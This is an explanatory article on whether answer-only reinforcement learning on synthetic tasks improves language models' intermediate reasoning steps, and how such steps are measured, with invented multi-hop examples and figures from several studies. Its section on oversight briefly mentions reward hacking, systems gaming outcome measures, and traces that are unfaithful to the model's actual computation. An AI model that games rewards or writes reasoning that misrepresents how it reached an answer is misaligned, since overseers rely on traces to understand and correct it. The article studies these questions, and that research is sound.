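# Does rewarding only the final answer on synthetic tasks make a model's intermediate reasoning steps more correct, and how does this compare with rewarding each step?

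## What are outcome rewards, process rewards and grounded reasoning steps?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and researchers call this text a reasoning trace. Developers improve these models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, a program or another model scores it, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can depend on the final answer alone or on each step of the trace. Which kind of score makes the steps more correct matters for accuracy. It also matters for safety, because people read traces to find out what a model is doing.

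Take the question "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?", an example from Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*. It concerns invented people, and the model receives short articles about them along with the question. On the surface this is a two-hop question, since it chains two relations, friend and nephew. The actual chain is longer. The solver first has to find the birdwatcher, and a nephew is a sibling's son, which takes two look-ups. Suppose that the articles make David the birdwatcher, Maria his only friend, Tom her only sibling, and Leo the only son of Tom and his wife Anna. A good trace would run roughly as follows:

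> The person whose hobby is birdwatching is David. The friend of David is Maria. A nephew is the son of a sibling. The sibling of Maria is Tom. The son of Tom is Leo. Answer: Leo.

David, Maria and Tom are the intermediate answers, the results of sub-questions that a solver must settle on the way to Leo.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The trace above earns 1, and a trace ending in any other name earns 0. A process reward depends on whether each step is correct, so the same trace earns four scores, one each for David, Maria, Tom and Leo. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the difference for learned reward models. Given a problem p and a trace τ with steps τ₁, …, τₙ, an outcome reward model returns a single number, r = R(p, τ). A process reward model (PRM)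 scores each step given the problem and the steps before it, rᵢ = R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ). A rule or a person can also score the steps.

The two rewards differ when a trace contains a false step but still reaches the right answer. In a second attempt, the model might write that Maria's sibling is Anna, who is actually her sister-in-law, and then that Anna's son is Leo. The last statement is true and the answer is right, so the outcome reward is still 1, but the process reward is 1, 1, 0, 1.

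### How answer-only training works

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer but not the steps leading to it, and the result of the check is the reward. Kabra and colleagues have the model put its answer between tags, then extract the answer and compare it with the stored one. On three of their four training datasets, an exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The fourth has questions whose answer can be several names, so its reward is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's names that are right with the share of the right names that it found. A model that gives one of two nephews and no wrong name earns about 0.67. Some set-ups also add a small reward for format. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) gave 0.2 for the correct format and 1.0 for the correct answer.

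A training algorithm then uses the reward to update the model. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate value model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question with one another. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that removing the value model saves a good deal of memory.

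The procedure starts by sampling a group of G answers from the current model and scoring each, which gives rewards r₁, …, r_G. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

Âᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The subscript t is the position of a token (a word or piece of a word) in answer i. The right side of the equation doesn't depend on t, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The update multiplies this advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, which raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Clipping the ratio, at 0.8 and 1.2 in Kabra and colleagues' runs, removes the gain from moving the probability much further in one update.

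Here is an invented group of four attempts at the birdwatching question. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Birdwatcher | Friend | Friend's sibling | Final answer | Outcome reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | David | Maria | Tom | Leo | 1 | +1 |
| B | David | Maria | Anna (wrong) | Leo | 1 | +1 |
| C | David | Maria | Tom | Omar (wrong) | 0 | −1 |
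| D | Paul (wrong) | Ruth (wrong) | Jack (wrong) | Ben (wrong) | 0 | −1 |

GRPO's formula does not account for whether each step is sound. It reinforces the false statement about Maria's family in attempt B exactly as strongly as the true statement in attempt A. In attempt C, the model got three things right before it misread the last article, and GRPO makes all three less likely along with the mistake.

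How strongly training reinforces a correct answer depends on how rare correct answers are. Kabra and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question for their smaller models. If one of the 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26, so a single trace that reaches the right answer by luck can have a large effect on the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

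*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards. It scores every step, normalizes those scores over all the steps in the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and the later ones. In the table, ten of the sixteen steps are right, so a right step normalizes to +0.77 and a wrong one to −1.29. The tokens naming Tom in A now get +1.55 and those naming Anna in B get −0.52, so the right step is rewarded and the wrong one is penalized. But the tokens naming Tom in C also get −0.52, even though that step is right, because a wrong step follows it. Process rewards of this kind give a finer signal than outcome rewards, but the signal for each step still depends partly on the steps after it.

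Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses no reward. It trains the model to imitate given solutions token by token. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO with one formula that gives each token a coefficient, which sets how strongly training adjusts that token's probability. Under SFT, the coefficient is 1 for every token of the supplied solution. Under GRPO, the model generates the solutions itself during training, and the coefficient varies with the reward. SFT can therefore show a model correct steps, but it does not identify which of the model's own steps were wrong, and a person or a model must write the solutions first.

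Kabra and colleagues found that models rewarded only for their final answers on fictional problems came to state more of the correct intermediate answers on real questions. There was reason to doubt that such training would improve the steps much, since Liu and colleagues argue that many verifiable rewards arrive only at the end of a trace and are too sparse to refine intermediate steps effectively.

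### Problems made by rule

The fictional problems are synthetic tasks: rules or templates generate them, and the answer is correct by construction. Three generators matter most here.

The birdwatching question comes from *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025), which generates random family trees, links people at random as friends, and gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Fixed sentence templates turn these facts into articles of about 160 tokens. Gong and colleagues also tried having a language model write the articles, but found factual errors in them. A grammar produces each question by nesting one relation inside another, and produces a matching query in the logic programming language Prolog. For the birdwatching question the query is `nephew(X2, Y), friend(X1, X2), hobby(X1, "birdwatching")`, and Prolog returns everyone who satisfies it. The articles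 state only immediate relations such as sibling and son, so "nephew" adds two reasoning steps and "second cousin" adds five. For their training data, Kabra and colleagues generated worlds of 25 people, put all 25 articles in the prompt, and left out counting questions so that a question of difficulty d takes exactly d hops from article to article.

*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also written GSM-Infinite, generates arithmetic word problems from random graphs whose nodes are quantities and whose edges record which quantity depends on which. "Eggs cost twice as much as tomatoes" is one edge. Some operations stay implicit. For example, if Mary earns 20 dollars in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, the solver has to infer that the day's total is a sum. The number of operations on the shortest path to the answer sets the difficulty. The generator can also attach irrelevant quantities,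 but nothing in the real problem depends on them, so they cannot change its answer. Kabra and colleagues used problems of 2 to 20 operations without these distractors.

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 task generators, each with its own checker, covering areas including algebra, geometry, logic, graphs and games. Each task must have answers that a program can verify, a solution space large enough to discourage narrow tricks, and parameters that control the difficulty. Two of the tasks recur in the work on multi-hop questions. One gives a family tree and asks how two people in it are related, which is the reverse of PhantomWiki's problem. The other is the knights and knaves puzzle, where the solver works out from a set of statements who tells the truth and who lies.

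Researchers like these tasks partly because the alternatives are poor. Kabra and colleagues say that human-written datasets are small and expensive, that data from language models is prone to invented facts, and that language models are slow and inaccurate checkers. A rule-based generator runs on an ordinary computer at almost no cost. PhantomWiki, for example, makes a world of 1,000 people, with articles and questions, in about three seconds. Adjustable difficulty is especially useful for GRPO, because a model learns nothing from a question it fails on every attempt, and easy questions let it earn some reward early on. And because the people are fictional, the model cannot have seen who Maria's brother is in its pretraining text and has to find the answer in the articles.

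However, the language in these tasks is simple, and it is far from obvious that practice on templated sentences should help with questions about the real world. Stojanovski and colleagues did find transfer between kinds of synthetic task. After training on algorithmic puzzles, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters rose from 24% to 53% on algebra tasks. Those figures count only final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning steps improved.

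### Four properties that are easy to confuse

"The model reasons better" can mean at least four things. The final answer may be correct more often. The reasoning trace may be better grounded, meaning more of its intermediate answers are correct given the supplied evidence. The trace may be valid, meaning every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Or it may be faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

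A reader who has the problem can check the first three. Attempt B above has a correct answer and an ungrounded step, and attempt C has correct intermediate answers and a wrong final one. Groundedness and validity are harder to separate. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, illustrate the difference with the claim that Einstein died in 1965. The claim is ungrounded if the source gives the year as 1955, and it is an invalid inference if earlier steps established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76.

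A trace can also be invalid even when every intermediate value is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from iGSM, a word-problem generator whose constructs GSM-Infinite borrows. The solver needs the number of organs in a manatee, which is the number of salivary glands, Q, plus the number of ilea, w. Q happens to equal A, the number of manatees in a salt marsh. A trace that computes A + w adds manatees to ilea but still gets the right number, so a check of the values alone would pass it.

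A correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace either. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch to imitate valid traces. On problems as hard as those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest test problems, which needed more operations than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. These models learned by SFT, so the figure does not measure the effect of an outcome reward, but it shows that a model can give correct answers with invalid traces even when every training example was valid. Valid traces with wrong answers also occur in their data, partly because their checker tests whether a step uses the right quantities but not whether it adds or multiplies them.

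Faithfulness can't be judged by comparing the trace with the problem, because it depends on how the model actually reached its answer. Suppose the model picks Leo because he is the only boy in the articles, then writes out the chain through David, Maria and Tom. The answer is correct and the trace is valid, but the trace is unfaithful. If the model really did go through Anna in attempt B, that trace is faithful but ungrounded. If it really did take Omar for Tom's son in attempt C, that trace is faithful but the answer is wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. If the answer doesn't change, the trace is weak evidence about the computation. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that "faithfulness" is most commonly used to mean consistency with the question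 and the earlier steps, which covers groundedness and validity but not the model's internal process.

### Why the steps matter for oversight

Developers and auditors use traces to debug models, look for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the intended task), and reconstruct what groups of AI agents did. These uses assume that the trace contains some reliable information about how the model reached its answer. But Puduppully and colleagues observe that prominent published training recipes, such as those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, mainly reward the outcome.

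Some safety researchers had argued for the opposite policy. In *The spectrum* (2022), the research non-profit Ought favored systems that people supervise step by step over systems that training optimizes end to end for results. It argued that step-by-step systems can work on problems where no one can observe the outcome, such as long-range forecasts, and that in the long term they help avoid catastrophes caused by systems gaming outcome measures. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) then applied the idea on a large scale at OpenAI, using 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

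*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback, suggests as a rule of thumb that outcome feedback is enough, and needs fewer labels, when only the final answer has to be correct, but that process feedback "or an approximation of it" helps if the trace should also contain few errors. Kabra and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the simplest reading of that rule, since their models received no feedback on the steps. The extent of the conflict depends on what they counted as a correct step.

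## How can one tell whether an intermediate step is correct?

Researchers check intermediate steps in five main ways. They search the trace for known intermediate answers, put the sub-questions to the model separately, replay the trace with a program, ask another language model to judge it, or have people mark it. These methods can disagree about the same trace. To see how, take an invented two-hop question, "In which country did the composer of *The Salt Road* grow up?", with four invented articles:

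- *The Salt Road* is an opera by Ida Holm, the first conductor of the Harbour Orchestra.
- Ida Holm, the first conductor of the Harbour Orchestra, grew up in Norway.
- Nils Berg composed the opera *The Salt Mill* and grew up in Norway.
- Clara Weiss composed the opera *The Glass Road* and grew up in Austria.

Ida Holm is the intermediate answer, or bridge, and Norway is the final answer. Suppose that a model writes these four traces:

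| Label | Trace |
|---|---|
| Sound chain | Ida Holm composed *The Salt Road*. Ida Holm grew up in Norway. Answer: Norway. |
| Candidate list | The composers in the articles are Ida Holm, Nils Berg and Clara Weiss. Most of them grew up in Norway. Answer: Norway. |
| Unnamed route | The composer of *The Salt Road* was the first conductor of the Harbour Orchestra. The first conductor of the Harbour Orchestra grew up in Norway. Answer: Norway. |
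| Wrong bridge | Nils Berg composed *The Salt Road*. Nils Berg grew up in Norway. Answer: Norway. |

All four end in the right answer, so each gets an outcome reward of 1. Only the sound chain and the unnamed route derive that answer. The candidate list contains no false statement, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because Holm could have been the exception. The wrong bridge mixes up two operas with similar titles and reaches Norway only because Berg happens to come from there too.

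### Searching the trace for known answers

The simplest measure is the containment rate. It needs a dataset that supplies the answer to every sub-question, and Kabra and colleagues used two of these, MuSiQue and CofCA. For each training checkpoint they plotted

containment rate for hop n = (traces that contain the reference answer to sub-question n) / (all traces)

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) joins single-hop questions from five existing datasets into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, so each question comes with sub-questions and their answers. Two questions could be joined if the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" has three steps: he died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. The model has to find these facts among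 20 paragraphs, some of which are included to mislead it.

A containment check takes little enough compute to run on every trace at every checkpoint, but it only shows that a name appears. It misjudges two of the four traces: it passes the candidate list, which doesn't identify the opera's composer, and fails the unnamed route, which identifies the right person without naming her. It would also pass a trace containing the words "the composer is not Ida Holm", or one in which the model copied out all four articles before guessing. If the check searched for only one spelling of an intermediate answer, it would miss some correct traces. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a study of self-improvement in language models, allows for such variation in final MuSiQue answers by scoring them against the dataset's official list of aliases.

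The last hop needs to be measured separately, because the answer to the last sub-question is the final answer. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on multi-hop inference, reports that MuSiQue's validation split has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions. These questions have 6,404 sub-answers in total, of which 2,417 (38%) are final answers. A containment rate that pools all the hops will therefore rise whenever answer accuracy rises, even if the model finds no more intermediate answers than before.

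A model can also find the final answer without the bridge. Trivedi and colleagues show this with a simple calculation. If a model gets each hop right with probability p, it gets all k hops right with probability at most pᵏ. If it can guess the last hop without the earlier answers with probability r, then r doesn't depend on the length of the chain. With p = 0.9 and four hops, working through every hop succeeds at most 66% of the time, so a shortcut with r = 0.7 would beat it. They give a real example from HotpotQA, an older dataset, in which the question asks about a satirical novel by whoever wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The supplied text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so the model doesn't need to know who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

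To remove such cases, Trivedi and colleagues masked the earlier answer in each sub-question and dropped the pair if a strong trained model could still answer it. A right answer on MuSiQue is therefore better evidence than one on HotpotQA that the model found the bridge. However, the filter can only catch shortcuts that the filtering model, which dates from 2021, could find.

A model may also answer from memory. If it knows from pretraining where Billy Giles died, a correct "Belfast" doesn't show that it read the articles. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed this by having a language model replace the names and other key details in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated the text into Chinese and back, and people checked the result. A language model also wrote one two-hop, one three-hop and one four-hop question for each passage, which gave 900 questions with 2,700 sub-questions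 and answers. When GPT-4 rated a sample for whether the answer followed from the question and the text, 92% to 94% passed, so a sound trace might still not match the reference answers in a few percent of cases.

### Asking the sub-questions separately

Wu and colleagues used their sub-questions differently. They asked the model each one separately and scored its answers by exact match and by F1, the measure of overlap that Kabra and colleagues also used as a reward. A question with N sub-questions then has N + 1 results, each right or wrong, which makes 2ᴺ⁺¹ possible patterns, or eight for a two-hop question. Wu and colleagues count a reasoning chain as correct if every result is right. If the main answer is right but a sub-answer is wrong, the model may have taken a shortcut. GPT-4 produced correct chains for only 36.3% of the dataset.

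This method does not use the trace. Suppose the model in the example correctly answers "Who composed *The Salt Road*?" and "In which country did Ida Holm grow up?" when asked each question separately. All four traces then get full marks, including the one with the wrong bridge, because the score depends only on the model and the question. Likewise, the 36.3% is not the share of GPT-4's written traces that were correct. A model may state a fact correctly when asked for it directly but get it wrong in the middle of a longer problem, or the reverse.

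The wording of the later sub-questions also matters. In MuSiQue they contain placeholders, so the second question here would read "In which country did #1 grow up?" *Compositional Self-Improvement* fills these with the reference answers in its starting set of 1,024 single-hop questions. A model tested this way can get the second hop right without having found Ida Holm. Filling in the model's own earlier answer avoids that, but then a model that wrongly named Nils Berg would be asked about Berg, reply "Norway", and match the reference. Separate sub-questions are most useful for showing whether a failure comes from a missing skill or from trouble combining skills.

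### Replaying the trace with a program

A program can check the trace itself if the problem has exact rules. Nwadike and colleagues recommend such checks wherever possible, for example recomputing the arithmetic, testing constraints or running a proof checker. They define two scores. Let v be 1 if step t of trace j passes the check and 0 if it fails, let T be the number of steps in that trace, and let N be the number of traces. Then

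step validity rate = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ vⱼ,ₜ

verified solution rate = (1/N) Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼ,ₜ

The step validity rate is the average share of Steps that pass in each trace. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step passes. In the example, if the final answer counts as a third step, the sound chain and the unnamed route pass all three steps. The candidate list fails at its conclusion and the wrong bridge fails at its first statement, so each passes two of three. The step validity rate is therefore (1 + 2/3 + 1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.83, and the verified solution rate is 2/4 = 0.5.

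A program can also be too strict. If it stores only the reference route, in which the solver looks up Ida Holm by name, it will reject the unnamed route. It will accept that route if it instead stores all the facts in the articles and accepts any chain that they support.

### What a program found in iGSM

Puduppully and colleagues applied this kind of check to iGSM, the generator of arithmetic word problems with the manatees and salt marshes. Each quantity in an iGSM problem has one definition, and all arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 makes 16. A trace defines one quantity per sentence. The program parses it and checks four things:

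1. Every name in a step already has a definition.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes for it.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity that the question asks for.

The models had 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from scratch by imitating valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. None of the experiments used reinforcement learning. Puduppully and colleagues tested the models on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty, including levels harder than any in training.

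| Operations | Right answer | Right answer and valid trace | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (hardest in training) | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, 750 right answers came with invalid traces. A reader could find the faults in 366 of these traces without looking at the problem. Nearly all of the 366 failed to parse, some because of small slips such as using a capital U after defining only a lowercase u. None of the 366 had an arithmetic error. The other 384 (51.2%) failed only when the program compared them with the problem, and in 377 of them a step used the wrong quantity.

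The answers in those 377 traces were mostly right by coincidence. In 234 of them, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the same value as the right one, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common in iGSM, which has only 23 possible values and where a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. The 31.6% is therefore a poor estimate for other tasks. The upward trend with difficulty is more likely to carry over, and it was stable across training runs. At 23 operations, the share of right answers with a valid trace was 68%, 68% and 71% in three runs, one of them twice as long as the others, although answer accuracy differed by about ten points between two runs of the same recipe. But all of these models were weaker than the original iGSM models, which reportedly gave right answers with valid traces on 76.8%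 of the hardest problems, against 39.7% here. A stronger model might show a smaller gap between how often its answer is right and how often both its answer and trace are.

The program also passed some bad traces, because it doesn't check how a step combines its quantities. On problems with 23 operations, 109 of the 1,735 traces that passed led to a wrong answer. On an easier problem, one trace that passed multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard.

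Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately bad traces. In one experiment, they paired every problem with the trace of a different problem. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of the problems within the training range. That is less surprising given that a model trained to give only the answer scored 88%. Most of the problems in that range are short, and a small network can evidently solve those without writing out the steps. On problems of 15 operations, the model trained on swapped traces fell to 20%, and beyond the training range it did about as well as always answering 0.

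Shuffled traces gave a different result. The researchers replaced the first sentences of each training trace with a block of the same tokens in random order and left the rest intact. With 10% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved 60% of the hardest problems, about the same as a model trained on clean traces (58%). With 30% shuffled, it still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model without traces. In one example, the first readable sentences after the block used two values from it, both correct. The shuffled text helped the model solve problems even though a person could not have followed it.

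None of these traces passed the program, because the scrambled block doesn't parse. The sentences after the block were usually well formed, and a step validity rate would have counted the sound ones. But the verified solution rate is zero whether the model scrambles one sentence or all of them.

A model may avoid unnecessary steps only because its training traces had none, not because it reasons well. Models with standard training almost never computed anything the question didn't need, which the iGSM paper interpreted as a sign of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the standard model.

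### Checking ordinary language

The iGSM program works because the traces follow a fixed format. Ordinary reasoning traces don't, so they need to be translated first. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model rewrite each step in a small formal language. The model writes each calculation as an expression that a computer can run. For each inference, it has to name the premises and, where possible, a standard pattern such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". A program then checks the calculations, the constraints and the order of the steps, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether a sentence supports the inference.

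The translation can introduce errors. If a trace breaks a rule in the problem, a translator with access to the trace may omit that rule and so make the trace look valid. Zhong and colleagues therefore have one model extract the facts and rules from the problem, without access to the trace, before a second model translates the trace. In the example, the first model would record "Ida Holm composed *The Salt Road*" before the second model received the claim about Nils Berg. Mistakes are still possible because the second model could clarify a vague step or correct a faulty one while translating it.

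### Asking a language model to judge

The most flexible method is to give another language model the problem and the whole trace and ask whether the reasoning is sound. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, did this for competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the judge. They asked the judge to go through the solution step by step and list any missing steps and any errors in calculation, logic or concepts, even if the final answer was right. The judge then had to finish with yes or no.

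One of their examples is a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model under test assumed the rhombus was a square, which the problem doesn't allow, but still reached the correct answer, 480. The judge flagged the assumption.

Wen and colleagues turn these verdicts into two scores. For one question, sample G traces. Let C be the number with a right answer, and D the number with both a right answer and sound reasoning. A sound trace that ends in a wrong answer doesn't count towards D. The share of correct answers whose reasoning is also correct is

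P(CC|CA) = D / C

The other score extends Pass@K, a common measure of whether at least one of K attempts gets the right answer. Writing choose(n, K) for the number of ways to pick K items from n,

Pass@K = 1 − choose(G − C, K) / choose(G, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − choose(G − D, K) / choose(G, K)

The fraction in each formula is the probability that K traces drawn at random from the G samples include no success. Both scores are averages over all questions.

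Say a model produces 16 traces for a question, with 8 right answers, 5 of them from sound traces. P(CC|CA) is 5/8, or 62.5%. The other scores depend on K:

| K | Pass@K | CoT-Pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 4 | 96% | 82% |
| 8 | more than 99.9% | 99% |

At K = 8 the two scores are nearly equal, although three of the eight right answers come from bad reasoning. A high K shows whether the model can reason soundly at least once in many attempts. K = 1 and P(CC|CA) are more useful for measuring how often it does so.

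CoT-Pass@1 and P(CC|CA) can move in opposite directions. If training raises the number of right answers out of 16 from 8 to 12, and the number of those with sound reasoning from 5 to 7, CoT-Pass@1 rises from 31% to 44% while P(CC|CA) falls from 62.5% to 58%. The model reaches right answers through sound reasoning more often, but a right answer is slightly weaker evidence of sound reasoning. P(CC|CA) is also undefined for a question that the model never gets right, so an average over questions has to leave those questions out or assign them a value.

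The judge makes mistakes, and Wen and colleagues observed that it could give different verdicts on the same trace. They ran it three times on each trace and reported results under three rules, which count a trace as correct if at least one verdict, a majority, or all three are yes. Suppose the judge's errors are independent and it accepts a bad trace 20% of the time. The all-three rule then accepts 0.8% of bad traces, the majority rule about 10%, and the at-least-one rule 49%. A stricter rule also rejects more good traces. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of them in a single attempt, the all-three rule rejects 27%.

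Independence is a strong assumption when one model reads the same text three times. If it mistakes two different operas, *The Salt Road* and *The Salt Mill*, for the same one, it may well do so every time, and then no voting rule helps. Wen and colleagues also checked difficult cases by hand and report that at least one of the three rules gave the right verdict in each. This is a weak test because, whenever the three verdicts are split, the at-least-one rule accepts the trace and the all-three rule rejects it, so one of them must be right. The check shows only that the judge was never unanimously wrong on the cases they examined.

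### Marking by people

Researchers usually test the other methods against human marking. A person can accept the unnamed route, reject the candidate list and notice the mix-up in the wrong bridge without needing any special format. The main obstacle is the amount of work. Wen and colleagues used a model judge because they had too many long solutions to check by hand. OpenAI's collection of 800,000 step labels remains useful because other researchers can test their methods on it without marking the steps themselves.

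Human markers also need precise instructions. The candidate list gets a perfect score if they check only whether each statement is true, but it fails at the end if they check whether each step follows from the articles and the earlier steps. Markers also need a rule for scoring the steps after an error. In the wrong-bridge example, the second sentence is true and the answer follows from what precedes it, so a marker could count one error or treat everything after the first sentence as worthless.

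Agreement between markers, a common check on quality, can be high by chance when few items are faulty. Wu and colleagues had two experts review each of 300 CofCA items (questions and answers, not model traces) and reported 94% agreement. If each expert had independently accepted 95% of the items at random, they would have agreed on about 90% of them. A study of traces should therefore report agreement on faulty traces separately.

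### How the measures score the four traces

In the table, 1 means that the measure accepts the trace. The rows for the model judge and for people show the results if neither made mistakes.

| Measure | Sound chain | Candidate list | Unnamed route | Wrong bridge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Containment of "Ida Holm" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sub-questions asked separately, if the model can answer both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
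| Program that accepts only the reference route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Program that accepts any supported route | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model judge, whole trace | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| People, share of steps correct | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.83 |

Containment and the more lenient program have the same average, but they disagree on half of the traces. Their averages could also diverge if training made the model write more candidate lists and fewer unnamed routes, because containment would rise while the share of valid traces fell. To justify using containment in place of a stricter measure, researchers would need to compare the two trace by trace. Even the strictest row does not show whether the model used the trace to reach its answer, which only causal tests can address.

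### Controls for a fair comparison

Longer traces raise some of these measures and lower others. Suppose that the context has 20 paragraphs, each about a different person. A trace that mentions two of these people at random has a 10% chance of containing the right name, and one that mentions ten has a 50% chance. Longer traces can therefore raise containment even if the reasoning is no better. They lower the verified solution rate, because there are more steps to get wrong. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, about 90% of five-step traces are fully valid, but only about 55% of 30-step traces are. A study that compares a model before and after training should report trace lengths and compare traces of similar length.

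Controlling for copying from the context requires a different method. One option is to count mentions of the wrong names as well as the right one. If the share of traces that mention the reference name rises from 40% to 60%, and the share that mention a typical distractor rises from 10% to 30%, the model may just be quoting more of the articles. A stricter option is to count a name only where the trace gives it as the answer to the sub-question. This would exclude names that are only listed as candidates, but it requires a parser or a judge.

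Answer accuracy also has to match, because a model that answers more questions correctly will usually state more correct intermediate answers, which makes it hard to tell whether its steps improved beyond that. Comparing only the traces behind right answers is not enough, because training changes which questions the model gets right. For example, a model might solve 100 easy problems, 99 of them with valid traces. After training, it solves the same problems in the same way, plus 50 hard ones, 34 of them with valid traces. Its share of valid traces among right answers drops from 99% to 89%, although nothing has become worse. The iGSM results suggest that this could happen in practice, since valid traces became rarer among right answers as the problems got harder. It is safer to compare the two versions of the model on questions that both answer correctly, and to report the traces behind wrong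 answers separately.

A study that relies on a judge has to measure the judge's errors by having people mark a random sample of traces from each model. If a judge accepts 20% of unsound traces and rejects 10% of sound ones, it understates a true rise in sound traces from 50% to 80% as a rise from 55% to 76%. The judge's error rate may also differ between models. If training makes the traces more fluent but leaves only half of them sound, and the judge now accepts 40% of the unsound ones, the measured share still rises from 55% to 65%.

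## What did training on fictional multi-hop questions do to the intermediate answers?

Kabra and colleagues found that containment rates rose for intermediate answers. It is less clear that the models also reasoned more correctly, because the study controls for only some of the other factors that can raise these rates.

### The experiment

The main results come from four small models: Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The Qwen names give the size in billions of parameters, and the Phi model has about 4 billion. Kabra and colleagues took 10,000 training questions from each of four generators (PhantomWiki, GSM-∞ and the two Reasoning Gym tasks on family trees and on knights and knaves). They trained each of these models separately on each dataset, using two random seeds, for a total of 32 runs. They also trained two larger models,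 Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, once on each dataset.

Each run went through its questions once. The settings in the paper's appendix imply two questions per update, so a full run took about 5,000 updates. Training the larger of the small models took about a day on four H100 GPUs. Attempts were limited to 4,096 tokens, and any that reached that limit before giving an answer received no reward. Many GRPO set-ups include a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but this one set the penalty to zero.

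The training prompts also contained worked examples, three for GSM-∞ and eleven for each of the other datasets. Their stated purpose was to show the model how to format its answer, but they also show it how to lay out its reasoning, which makes the result on intermediate answers harder to interpret.

The researchers tested models on 500 randomly chosen questions from each of five datasets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, CofCA and SynthWorlds-RM. The first two have two-hop questions based on Wikipedia. SynthWorlds-RM draws on the Wikidata database and has questions of up to six hops. Each prompt contained all the evidence needed to answer the question, along with irrelevant paragraphs.

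### Better answers to real questions

The small models improved on all five test sets, and the smallest improved most. Training Qwen3-0.6B on PhantomWiki raised its F1 score by 56% to 131%, depending on the test set. These are relative gains from a low starting point. The untrained model scored 0.14 on MuSiQue, so even a 131% gain there would raise that to only 0.32. Training on knights and knaves puzzles also helped, although they don't involve documents or a chain of look-ups.

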